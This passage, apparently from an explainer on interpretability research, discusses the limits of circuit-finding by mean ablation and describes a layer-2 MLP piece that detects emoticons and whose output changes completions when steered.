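They think the same problem affects much of the research that identifies circuits by switching off everything else. It may affect the circuit of 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, because they tested it with every other neuron fixed at its average. Likewise, even if a handful of phrase neurons were enough to preserve a prediction, the model might normally depend on other neurons too.

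The study's closest example of an MLP phrase detector whose output demonstrably matters is a piece in layer 2 that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. When Braun and colleagues changed the direction that this piece writes, the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, so something later in the model must use the piece's output. They say they picked this example because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, and they didn't test whether the piece shares neurons with detectors for unrelated text. They mostly leave to future work how pieces interact inside the MLP's neurons, where a conjunction in superposition would take place.
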